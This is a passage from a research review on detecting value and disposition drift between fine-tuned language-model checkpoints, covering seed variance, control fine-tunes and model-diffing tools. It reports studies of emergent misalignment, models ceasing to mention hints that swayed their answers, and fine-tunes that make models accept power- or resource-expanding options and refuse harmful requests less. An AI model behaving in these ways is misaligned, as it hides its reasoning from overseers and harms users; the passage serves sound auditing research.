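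Three runs are enough to show that a problem exists, but too few to measure its size well. The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Treating 4.4 as the true value, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability, and about 40 runs for an effect of 3.2 points, neither of which was feasible for them. The one accuracy effect they kept, 6.9 points, is also smaller than the gap between seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models.

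The seeds affected some behaviours more than others. The low-scoring model failed to give its final answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. But all three almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. In another case, a new seed reduced the share of true statements that a model identified as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. The researchers saw this as a shift in its default answer rather than a loss of ability. A developer therefore needs a separate null distribution for each behaviour, because one behaviour can be stable across seeds while others vary.

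Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for something closer to values: 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for keeping things as they are. They compared a model's choices on a neutral prompt with its choices on a matching prompt designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, with negative scores meaning the opposite of the human bias. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination.

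When OLMo was trained on the Tulu-2 dataset with three different seeds, its status quo bias was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Its negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight, was −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. The three models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were nearly identical at 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have missed these differences. A developer who compared biases using single runs could have reported value drift in either direction.

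These are some of the least stable biases. The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, was positive under all three seeds. Averaged over all the biases, the spread across seeds was only slightly larger than for the subjects within MMLU. Averaging the three seeds also partly reproduced the pattern of biases in the original, fully fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. So the biases are partly a stable product of the training recipe, but a single run is a poor way to measure them.

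Itzhak and colleagues also found that models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in pretraining data, so this comparison cannot show how much would change if somebody pretrained OLMo again on the same text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did use repeated pretraining runs. They attributed about 49% of the variance in refusal rates among 150 safety-trained models to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular base model trained on those data, and 19% to the post-training seed, with wide uncertainty around all three shares.

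Other researchers have seen apparently significant effects disappear when they retrained. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that enlarging a training set from 2,000 to 2,348 items changed a model's score by 0.010, with an interval across the test items that excluded zero. The effect disappeared with three new seeds. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 761 fine-tuning runs to test whether the order in which a model learns mathematical skills matters. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points, above the 5.4 points their three-seed comparison could reliably detect. One rerun gave a difference of 1.5 points in the same direction, and another gave 1.0 point in the opposite direction. They had picked this pair because its difference was the largest of six, so chance had probably inflated it.

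Evaluation noise can be larger than run-to-run variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three independent runs of one method, and standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points when fixed checkpoints were retested, with the highest coming from a test with only 30 prompts. In such a case the developer should spend any additional budget on evaluation, but needs repeated runs to discover this.

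### Is it worth the cost?

Training is expensive, and small effects need many runs. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison of two recipes will detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, with k runs of each:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × σ × √(2/k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. If it is 2 points, as in the invented example, five runs of each recipe can detect a difference of about 3.5 points. Detecting a difference of one point would take 63 runs of each. (With very few runs the formula is somewhat optimistic, because it treats σ as known.)

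Cost and computing time limit repeated training even in modest experiments. When Fraser and colleagues extended their work to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one fine-tuning run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they repeated the training only on Alpaca. Itzhak and colleagues needed five days on four graphics processors for each OLMo run and ten for each T5 run. A company that spends months pretraining a flagship model is not going to train it five times to measure the variation between runs.

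But the budget for evaluation is also limited, and developers often spend it on prompts that can no longer tell them much. Suppose that each training run costs as much as C answers, counting both the generation and the scoring of an answer. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of prompts per run, with one answer to each:

prompts per run = √(C × sampling variance of one answer / run-to-run variance)

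In the invented example, one answer has a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 and the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.017, so sampling noise equals run-to-run variation at about 360 prompts per run. If a run costs as much as 10,000 answers, the company should use about 1,900 prompts per run and spend the rest of its money on more runs. If a run costs as much as a million answers, it should use about 19,000. The formula assumes the company can afford at least two runs, which it usually can for a short LoRA fine-tune.

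Bethard raises a different objection, that varying only the seed produces "a small biased slice" of the models a method can yield, because the learning rate, the length of training and other settings can vary too. He reviewed 85 papers on language processing that mentioned random seeds, and found that 24 varied only the seed when comparing the performance of methods. He recommends varying all the settings when comparing whole families of models.

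Whether this applies depends on the claim. Bethard had in mind comparisons between model designs, where no particular learning rate is part of the question. If a developer asks whether one exact recipe lowers refusals, the settings are fixed by definition, and the right comparison is with replicates that vary only the random choices. But "training on short answers lowers refusals" is a broader claim, and it should still hold if the learning rate changes within reason. The settings can matter a good deal. Choi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same task with two recipes, and the share of failed runs was 21% with one and 2% with the other. The second recipe used longer training and a smaller learning rate, but it also differed in several other settings.

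Judging a checkpoint only against other runs of the same recipe is also risky, because an erratic recipe produces a null distribution so wide that almost any model will fit inside it. Even if the company's rise to 17% came from an unlucky seed, nobody intended it, and the direct comparison between the two checkpoints is still the relevant one for deciding whether to release.

If a company trains five models and releases the least harmful, that model should be compared with the least harmful of five trained with the old recipe. A replicate chosen at random would on average look more harmful than the released model, even if the recipes were identical. A developer should therefore record the runs it discards as well as the one it keeps.

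### When nobody can repeat the run

Developers of large models have several cheaper substitutes for repeated training runs, but each one leaves out some of the variation between runs or assumes that the variation is the same in other settings.

The simplest option is to repeat only the last stage of training. For example, a company might run preference training five times from the same supervised fine-tuned model. If the old and new checkpoints both started from that model, this gives the right null for a claim about what the last stage did to it, but not for a claim about the whole pipeline. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of its final stage from one shared starting model, and reports that its results do not measure the variation of the full pipeline. A company that expects to apply the same final stage to next year's base model has to assume that the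 base model makes little difference. The refusal rates of the 150 safety-trained models give it reason to doubt that assumption.

A fork starts even later. The developer reloads a checkpoint saved when training was, say, 90% complete, and finishes the run several times with the remaining data in different orders. Each fork takes a tenth of the compute of a full run. But the forks share everything that happened before the checkpoint, so any disposition that had settled by then will be the same in all of them. *Value Drifts* found that a model's stances changed little after supervised fine-tuning, so forks taken during preference training would probably have nearly identical stances, even if a fresh run of the whole pipeline would have produced different ones. Forks therefore tend to make the null distribution too narrow, and an auditor who relies on them will raise too many false alarms.

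A developer can repeat the whole training process with small replicas, but these are different models from the one being studied. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured noise with 26 five-minute training runs on a desktop computer, using a model of about 50 million weights for the unchanged recipe. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.038 on its measure of prediction error, while one design change improved the score by 0.353, so the replicas could easily detect that effect. The paper notes that its runs varied only the starting weights, kept the data order fixed, used one machine, and did not test whether longer training would be less noisy. Anyone who applies such a figure to a large model has to assume that noise stays the same, or changes in a known way, as models grow. A very small model may also lack the disposition that the developer wants to measure.

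The easiest substitute is to reuse the variance measured on earlier models, such as the spread between seeds for last year's recipe. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* shows that this can fail badly. In an earlier experiment, three runs of a related recipe had differed by only 0.16 points on a mathematics test. When the researchers trained one of their new recipes a second time, the two runs differed by 13 to 15 times as much. If they had used the old figure as their null, they could have mistaken a one-point difference for a clear result.

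A new dataset can have the same effect with everything else nearly unchanged. Choi and colleagues trained a BERT model to detect invented facts in answers to questions, and it reached the minimum score in all 59 runs. When they used the same training procedure on dialogues, the model fell short in 20 of 29 runs. Borrowing a variance estimate from a different training setup is most dangerous when a developer has changed the data, which is the usual reason for comparing checkpoints.

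A company might instead use the differences between its past releases as the null. Those releases came from different recipes, so their spread includes real effects of training as well as chance. This would make the null too wide, and a steady drift over several releases could look normal.

A developer with only one run of each recipe can at least report how much run-to-run variation would explain the change. With one old model at 12% and one new model at 17%, each tested on 1,000 requests, the difference stops being significant at the 5% level if the run-to-run standard deviation exceeds about 1.4 points. Readers can compare this threshold with what they know about run-to-run variation in similar models. In the invented example, the true standard deviation was 1.7 points, so a careful reader would have withheld judgement. A rise from 12% to 40% would have been significant at any plausible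 standard deviation.

Even a full set of replicates can show only whether a recipe reliably produces a change. If five models trained for brevity all refuse less than the model they started from, the drop isn't specific to one run, but the shorter answers may not have caused it.

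## The view that the null must come from control fine-tunes

The brevity-trained models might refuse less often simply because they were fine-tuned, as Fraser and colleagues' models did after training on ordinary questions and answers. Another replicate would not show whether fine-tuning alone is the cause, because it too would be fine-tuned on short answers.

A control fine-tune separates the two. The company can train several controls on the same prompts with answers of ordinary length, and use their scores as its null distribution. People who favour this approach accept that seed replicates show how much a recipe's results vary, but they argue that only a run without the content in question can show what that content caused.

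### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose the original model refuses 24% of borderline requests, the brevity-trained models refuse 17% on average, and the controls refuse 20%. The effect of the short answers is then a difference of differences:

(17 − 24) − (20 − 24) = −3 percentage points

The short answers account for 3 points of the 7-point drop. The other 4 points are generic drift, meaning the change that the same fine-tuning causes without the content in question.

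The original model's 24% cancels out, so the company could find the 3 points by comparing the two groups directly. It still needs the original score to measure the other 4, and it has to test all the models under the same conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which would be enough to create or hide the effect in this example.

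A comparison with controls is also noisier than a comparison with the original model. The original is a single fixed checkpoint, so only the new models contribute run-to-run variation. With R runs and a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the standard error (the typical error in an average) is σ/√R. Controls also vary from run to run, so comparing against R of them raises the standard error to σ√(2/R). If σ is 2 points, five brevity-trained models give a standard error of 0.9 points against the original. To match that precision against controls, the company would need ten brevity-trained models and ten controls, four times as many training runs in total.

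Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built matched controls into a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers. Some kinds of misbehaviour are common even before fine-tuning, so they measure each change as a share of the room left for it to grow:

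change = (new rate − original rate) / (1 − original rate)

On this scale, the gap between a harmful fine-tune and its control depends partly on the original model's rate. A 10-point gap counts as 0.10 if the original model never showed the behaviour, but as 0.25 if it already did so 60% of the time. The original models' rates of deception were between 46% and 70%, so a modest gap in deception can look large.

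The harmful fine-tunes became more willing to provide dangerous content, by about 0.17 on average, while the controls' overall change was near zero. The benchmark's provocative prompts alone can't explain the bad behaviour, because the controls would have shown it too.

One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed under any of the harmful datasets. It may resist emergent misalignment, or it may not have learned from the data. Two of the datasets were meant to teach hallucination and sycophancy directly, and the model showed neither on the few suitable test questions (23 and 71). Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA adapters left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. So when a fine-tune looks just like its control, an auditor should check whether the model learned what the data was meant to teach.

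### What a control can hold fixed

Researchers use several kinds of control, which differ in how much they change.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers instead of rewritten ones | Prompts, settings and number of examples | The style of the answers |
| Original answers cut to a matching length | The same, plus the length of the training answers | The wording, and whatever the cut removes |
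| Correct answers instead of harmful ones | Questions, settings and number of examples | Whether the advice is sound |
| Preference labels swapped in a random half of the pairs | Prompts, both answers and amount of training | Whether there is an overall preference to learn |
| Ordinary text, such as Wikipedia or code | Model, optimiser and number of tokens | Subject, format and purpose |
| Text with its words shuffled | Documents and word frequencies | Word order |
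| A random weight change | The size of the change to each weight matrix | The direction of the change, which training no longer determines |

The right control depends on the claim. The company with the brief chat model needs a control fine-tuned on the original answers, because its claim is about the effect of shortening them. Someone who claims that safety training leaves a recognisable mark on the weights has to show that fine-tuning on Wikipedia doesn't leave the same mark.

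Some controls are much more exact than a swap of datasets. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes training a public model on the words that a teacher model chose in response to a set of prompts. One control replaces those choices with random ones. A second keeps exactly the same words but rearranges them so that half the prompts get a different word from the one the teacher chose. If the teacher favors certain words overall, this control's training data will reflect that too, so any advantage the original data has over it must come from which word the teacher chose for which prompt. A third control uses the public model's own first choices instead of the teacher's.

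A control can also show that a training objective caused an unwanted side effect. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) concerns methods that train a model to keep its answer when a prompt contains a biasing hint. One method reduced the targeted bias, but when a hint still changed the model's answer, the model became much less likely to mention the hint. Controls trained on unbiased prompts mentioned it about as often as the original model, so the training objective caused the drop, not fine-tuning in general.

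### Short answers in Korean

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the brevity example. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer Korean. An unmodified copy of the model answered a set of prompts, a rule-based program rewrote the answers, and Han trained adapters for every linear layer on 519 of the rewritten answers. After training, the share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152 in the first of three runs.

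None of this training was about social bias. Han then tested the models on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of socially loaded questions about people. In 8,139 of the questions, the text is ambiguous, so the right response is that the answer is unknown. The original model still named someone in 18.59% of these cases, a share Han calls the answer rate.

The "neutral" controls were trained on the same 519 prompts, paired with the unmodified model's original answers. Han later added two more kinds of training answer and trained three models on each. Answer rates changed as follows, in percentage points relative to the original model.

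| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original (neutral) | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original, cut to the length of the rewritten ones | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, but with hedges kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

KoBBQ builds many questions from one template by changing a few words, so its questions are not independent. The 8,139 questions came from only 264 templates, so Han estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. For the first style model, the 95% interval for the change from the original ran from +0.27 to +2.58 points. For the other two, it ran from −0.51 to +1.44 and from −0.42 to +1.86, so neither increase is established on its own. The evidence for a difference between the style models and the neutral ones is stronger. The average gap was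 2.34 points, with an interval from 1.18 to 3.60, and each of the nine pairs of a style model and a neutral model had an interval that excluded zero.

The comparison with controls looks so much stronger partly because the controls moved too. About two-thirds of the 2.34-point gap comes from the fall in the neutral models' answer rate. This is surprising because their training answers came from an unmodified copy of the same model, so one might have expected little change. If a company released the style model, users would get a chatbot that answers ambiguous questions slightly more often than the original, by less than a point on average. A researcher who wants to know what the rewriting did would compare the style model with the controls instead, and would correctly put the effect at more than two points.

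Those intervals cover uncertainty about the questions, and the only evidence about variation in training comes from the three runs of each kind. Han also ran a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the six models into two groups would separate their scores at least as well as the actual division. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, and two of them separate the scores completely, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is what Han found. With four models of each kind, complete separation would have given 2/70, or about 0.03.

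The style answers were much shorter than the neutral ones, so Han tested whether length alone explained the result. For the third kind of training answer, Han cut each original answer at the end of a sentence, to about the length of its rewritten version. Before seeing any scores, Han wrote down that a result within the range of the style models would suggest length was the cause, while a result within the neutral range would suggest the rest of the rewriting was. The result fell between the two ranges, which Han had decided in advance to treat as inconclusive.

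Two further checks showed why this control was hard to interpret. Models trained on the cut answers still wrote answers of about 1,300 characters, so training had not taught them to be brief. Cutting the answers had also removed their later parts, where the model often qualified what it had said. The share of training answers with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%. The cut answers were meant to differ from the neutral ones only in length, but they also sounded more certain.

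The fourth kind of answer was meant to fix this by being short while keeping the hedges and questions. The models trained on it learned to be brief, with a median of 195 characters. But their scores spread over 4.23 points, compared with at most 0.88 for any of the others, so their average means very little. The training answers also differed in a new way, since 15.2% of them ended with a question, compared with 3.1% of the style answers. Han concludes that the form of the training answers matters, but that the experiment cannot show which feature of that form is responsible.

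This fourth group also shows that a single pair of runs can mislead. Compared run by run with the neutral models, these models' answer rates were 0.75 points higher, 3.31 points higher and 0.92 points lower. Domingues and colleagues trained each harmful model and its control once, with the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference between them. But a shared seed only gives both runs the same random choices, and the difference could change under another seed. They acknowledge that their intervals leave out variation between seeds.

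### Weight changes that look alike

Controls matter just as much when researchers study a model's internals. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) used them to test whether training a model to follow instructions or preferences changes its weights in a distinctive way.

The weights of a model are arranged in large tables called matrices, and fine-tuning adds a matrix of changes to each one. Mathematicians can break any such change down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, written σ. The rank of the change is the number of directions with a strength above zero. A low rank would suggest a small, targeted change, while a high rank would suggest a diffuse one. In practice, fine-tuning changes every direction at least slightly, so researchers use softer measures. One is to count the directions that have at least 1% of the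 strength of the strongest. Another is stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and r is the number of directions. Stable rank equals r when all the directions are equally strong and is close to 1 when one dominates.

These two measures can differ widely for the same change. If a change has 100 directions, one of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1, all 100 pass the 1% threshold and the change looks completely diffuse, but its stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. In a square matrix of random numbers with 100 directions, nearly all of them would also pass, but the stable rank would be about 25. The count misses this difference because it gives weak directions above the threshold the same weight as strong ones. The threshold is also arbitrary. When Altaf raised it from 1% to 10%, the gap between instruction training and noise grew from 2% to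 18%.

Altaf fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code and shuffled Wikipedia text, using about the same number of tokens of each. The DPO runs started from the instruction-trained model. Both measures below are percentages of their maximum, averaged over the model's matrices.

| Training | Directions above 1% | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 97.3 | 9.7 |
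| Wikipedia | 97.2 | 9.3 |
| Python code | 97.5 | 9.4 |
| Wikipedia with its words shuffled | 94.1 | 4.2 |
| DPO with real preferences | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped | 96.7 | 5.5 |
| Random noise | 99.6 | 43.6 |

Every fine-tune had a stable rank far from that of noise. Training on instructions, Wikipedia and code produced nearly the same value, with differences too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who had compared only the instruction-trained model with noise might therefore have wrongly attributed the concentrated change to learning to follow instructions. Shuffled text, which teaches little beyond word frequencies, produced an even more concentrated change, and Altaf could not explain why. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the kind of data did affect stable rank, but instructions fell between Wikipedia and code.

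The DPO control is the most relevant to values. Altaf used 10,000 pairs of answers, and for the control swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. The model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer in 65% of about 190 new pairs, and a second run reached 74%. The control scored 51%, close to guessing. Only the model trained on real preferences had learned some of them, yet its weight changes had the same size and almost the same stable rank as the control's.

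Altaf also learned little about preferences from the strongest directions. Those of the real DPO run overlapped with the control's by 0.27 and with those of its own second seed by 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the other datasets, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped more (0.26 to 0.32) than runs on different kinds (0.20 to 0.22), so the directions did carry some information about the data. Altaf tested DPO on only one small model, with fairly weak preference learning, so stronger preference training might have a clearer effect on the directions.

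The last control involved no training. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues had argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it hardly alters the effective rank of a model's full weight matrices. Effective rank is another measure of how many directions a matrix uses. Altaf added random numbers to the weights of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, scaling them so that each matrix changed by as much as it had in the model's real post-training. The effective rank moved by only about 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4.1% and 5.8% in three attempts.

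Some of these answers failed because they ran past the length limit, but only 7% to 8% of the finished answers were right, compared with 63% for the intact model. The real post-training moved the effective rank by 0.13% and produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether the model ends up useful or broken, at least in this one model on this one test. Altaf claims only that this measure can't be used to settle whether post-training is deep.

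Altaf also found a more basic error that a rank measure would miss, which is comparing a model with the wrong base. The published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B shares no starting weights with the main published version of its base model. Its real parent was a checkpoint stored elsewhere. The difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the 8.0% for the true pair. An auditor can catch this mistake by first checking how similar the two sets of weights are.

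### Why controls are hard to match

Researchers often cannot match everything even when they know what they would like to hold fixed. The number of tokens in a training run is

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

Altaf's instruction examples averaged about 175 tokens and the pieces of code about 480. With 16 examples per step, the same number of tokens took about 1,840 steps for instructions but 680 for code. A further run on code with nearly as many steps as the instruction run used more than two and a half times as many tokens, and its stable rank rose from 9.4% to 11.4% of the maximum. That rise is larger than any difference between instructions, Wikipedia and code in the matched-token runs. Altaf could have matched both tokens and steps by cutting the code into shorter pieces or putting fewer pieces in each step, but then the content or the settings would have differed.

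Another mismatch was that the instruction run trained only on the tokens in the answers, whereas the Wikipedia and code runs trained on every token. So although each model processed about the same amount of text, the instruction-trained model was trained to predict less of it.

Close matching can also limit which examples a researcher can use. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examines why a small reasoning model got worse after training on corrections written with access to extra information. Its controls replace the corrections with correct solutions from the original model and keep the same question order, batch positions and length limit. The model scored 56.53 when corrections replaced half of the training data. The matched control scored 60.68, close to the original, so training on a small dataset doesn't explain the decline. In a stricter test,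 the corrections and the original model's solutions had to continue from the same partial solution. The original model produced a usable correct continuation for only 76 of 100 partial solutions, so this test leaves out the ones that were hardest for it to complete correctly.

One response is to run several imperfect controls with different faults. On Qwen, instruction training fell between the two code runs in stable rank, so it doesn't look special under either way of matching. Kaplan instead varied the amount of harmful content in steps. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, changing only the share of answers that contained subtly bad advice. With reasoning switched off, the model became less likely to turn down options that would expand its own resources or influence. Compared with a control trained only on good advice, the drop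 was 4.7 points when a quarter of the answers were bad, 15.0 at half, 30.4 at three-quarters and 42.9 when all were bad.

A steady increase like this is hard to attribute to an unlucky run, but it doesn't rule out every confounding factor. If the bad answers were also more confident in tone than the good ones, confident writing in the training data would increase at the same rate as the bad advice.

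### The drift that subtraction removes

A control can also hide a real problem. Kaplan's control models, trained only on correct medical advice, refused fewer harmful requests than the models they came from. Refusals fell by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning switched off. These figures are rough, because the test had only 35 requests and the margins of error were around 15 points. Kaplan treats the comparisons as exploratory because he hadn't planned them in advance. The results do agree with what Fraser and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning.

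Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Llama on sound medical advice and wants to know whether this made the model less safe. It compares the model with a control fine-tuned on equally sound advice in another style. The two might refuse harmful requests equally often, so the reported effect would be zero, even though both refuse much less often than the original Llama. The hospital didn't want that drop, and it may well be a change in values, although the style of the advice didn't cause it.

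Kaplan's results for Qwen with reasoning switched on show how to report both parts. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the control trained on good advice refused 78.6%, and the model trained on bad advice refused 62.3%. Of the 24.8-point drop, 8.5 points came with fine-tuning on good advice (a difference too small for this test to confirm) and another 16.3 with the bad advice. Reporting both comparisons shows readers the full drop without attributing the first 8.5 points, about a third of it, to the bad advice.

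Comparing a model's internals only with the original's, without a control, can lead to the opposite mistake, where a harmless fine-tune looks dangerous. Kaplan also tracked how far Qwen's activations moved along a direction that other researchers had associated with power-seeking. Training on good advice moved them about twice as far as adding the bad advice then did, yet the model trained on good advice didn't behave any worse on questions about its own resources and influence.

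The choice of control determines what counts as generic drift. Comparing two training runs cannot reveal harm from anything they share, including their prompts, learning rate and length. If the brevity company's 20,000 prompts included hundreds of risky requests that the training answers fulfilled, both the short and the ordinary answers might teach the model to comply. The company would see a large drop from the original in both groups and no difference between them. To find out whether the prompts caused the drop, it would need another control with different prompts.

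Comparing the new model with the original helps the company decide whether to release it, and comparing it with controls helps the company decide what to fix. If the controls and the brevity-trained models both have refusal rates 7 points below the original's, rewriting the short answers probably won't help, and the company might lower the learning rate or add examples of appropriate refusals. If only the brevity-trained models refuse less, the company should examine the short answers.

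In the Korean experiment, the effect of the style and the generic drift went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. A team that looked only at the small change from the original model might have dismissed it, then been surprised when a gentler training recipe with less drift produced a bigger change. Making both comparisons would have warned the team, although neither could have shown what changed inside the model to make it answer more often.

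## The view that internal features, tested causally, show what changed

Han could measure how often the Korean models named someone, but not what had changed inside them. Some researchers think the comparison should begin with those internal changes. They look for features that differ between two checkpoints, then test each one by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the model's activations as it writes. If steering changes the model's behaviour, the feature matters, even if nobody had thought to test for that behaviour.

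The best argument for this view is that a behavioural test finds only what its prompts bring out. Two kinds of search missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman, because few of their prompts could have revealed it. An internal comparison still needs text that activates the relevant feature, but the feature doesn't have to affect the model's behaviour. An auditor might therefore notice a change before anyone has found a prompt that reveals it in the model's behaviour.

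Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a smaller model from DeepSeek and found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. They had not known about this difference beforehand. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts that it would normally refuse to, though it mostly made up the words.

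### One dictionary for two models

For each token of text, a crosscoder's shared list holds one number per feature, f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of them zero. Two decoders use these numbers to rebuild the activations of each model:

old activations ≈ f₁ × d₁(old) + f₂ × d₂(old) + … + constant

new activations ≈ f₁ × d₁(new) + f₂ × d₂(new) + … + constant

Here dⱼ(old) and dⱼ(new) are the directions of feature j in the two models. The length of a direction, written ‖d‖, shows how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

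Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼ(new)‖ − ‖dⱼ(old)‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

A value of 1 means the feature contributes only to the new model, 0 means it contributes only to the old one, and ½ means it contributes equally to both. Minder and colleagues, who compared base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, label features above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only" and those from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared".

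Many important changes would fall outside these groups. Suppose the brevity-trained model has a feature for requests for short answers, with a length of 2 in the old version and 3 in the new. Its Δ is about 0.67, so an auditor who read only the list of new features would miss it, even though training had made it 50% stronger.

### How an old feature comes to look new

The crosscoder also needs something that keeps most of the numbers at zero. Lindsey and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds this amount to the training loss for every feature:

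λ × fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(old)‖ + ‖dⱼ(new)‖)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In 2025, Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look new.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the crosscoder's penalty reduces a concept's contribution in one model to zero, even though that model has the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the new model's activations and 0.4 units to the old model's. For each model, the crosscoder sets the contribution r to minimise (true contribution − r)² + λr, where λr is the penalty. The best r is the true contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, r is 1.5 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The feature then looks exclusive to the new model, although the old model had it at a fifth of the strength.

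In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. When both models contain a concept, the crosscoder can represent it with a single feature that has a direction in each model, or with two features, one with a direction only in the old model and the other with a direction only in the new. The total penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't push the crosscoder towards the single feature. If the crosscoder uses two, an auditor would see one concept disappear and another appear. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with exactly the same direction in the two models.

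Their test for both faults, latent scaling, takes a feature's direction in the new model and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activations. For the old model, β minimises

Σ ‖β × fⱼ × dⱼ(new) − old activations‖²

summed over many tokens. The ratio ν = β(old) / β(new) is near 0 for a feature that really is specific to the new model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. For the shrunken concept above, ν is 0.2. To tell the faults apart, Minder and colleagues split the old model's activations into the part that the crosscoder had rebuilt and the part it had missed. Shrinkage leaves traces of the concept in the missed part, while decoupling leaves them in the rebuilt part, under other features.

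Their L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most failed the test for being chat-specific, which required a ratio below 0.2 on the missed part and below 0.5 on the rebuilt part. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 at a time. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't push short directions to zero, and a concept split across two features uses two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

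Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by Δ. Over the opening tokens of an answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so a high Δ did not indicate importance there. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), concludes that such comparisons depend on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models.

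BatchTopK leaves other problems unsolved. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap on the opening tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish a concept that chat training had created from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. The distinction matters to an auditor worried about value drift, because a model might start to apply an existing concept, such as flattery, to people it used to treat frankly.

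### Training on the difference itself

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and training favors those that help reconstruct both models over those that help with only one, so it tends to leave out small differences. A diff-SAE avoids this by training on the new model's activations minus the old model's, which cancels out whatever the two have in common. When members of the same team tried this on the two Gemma models, the diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap over whole answers, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller diff-SAE, with 2,304 features, closed 82%.

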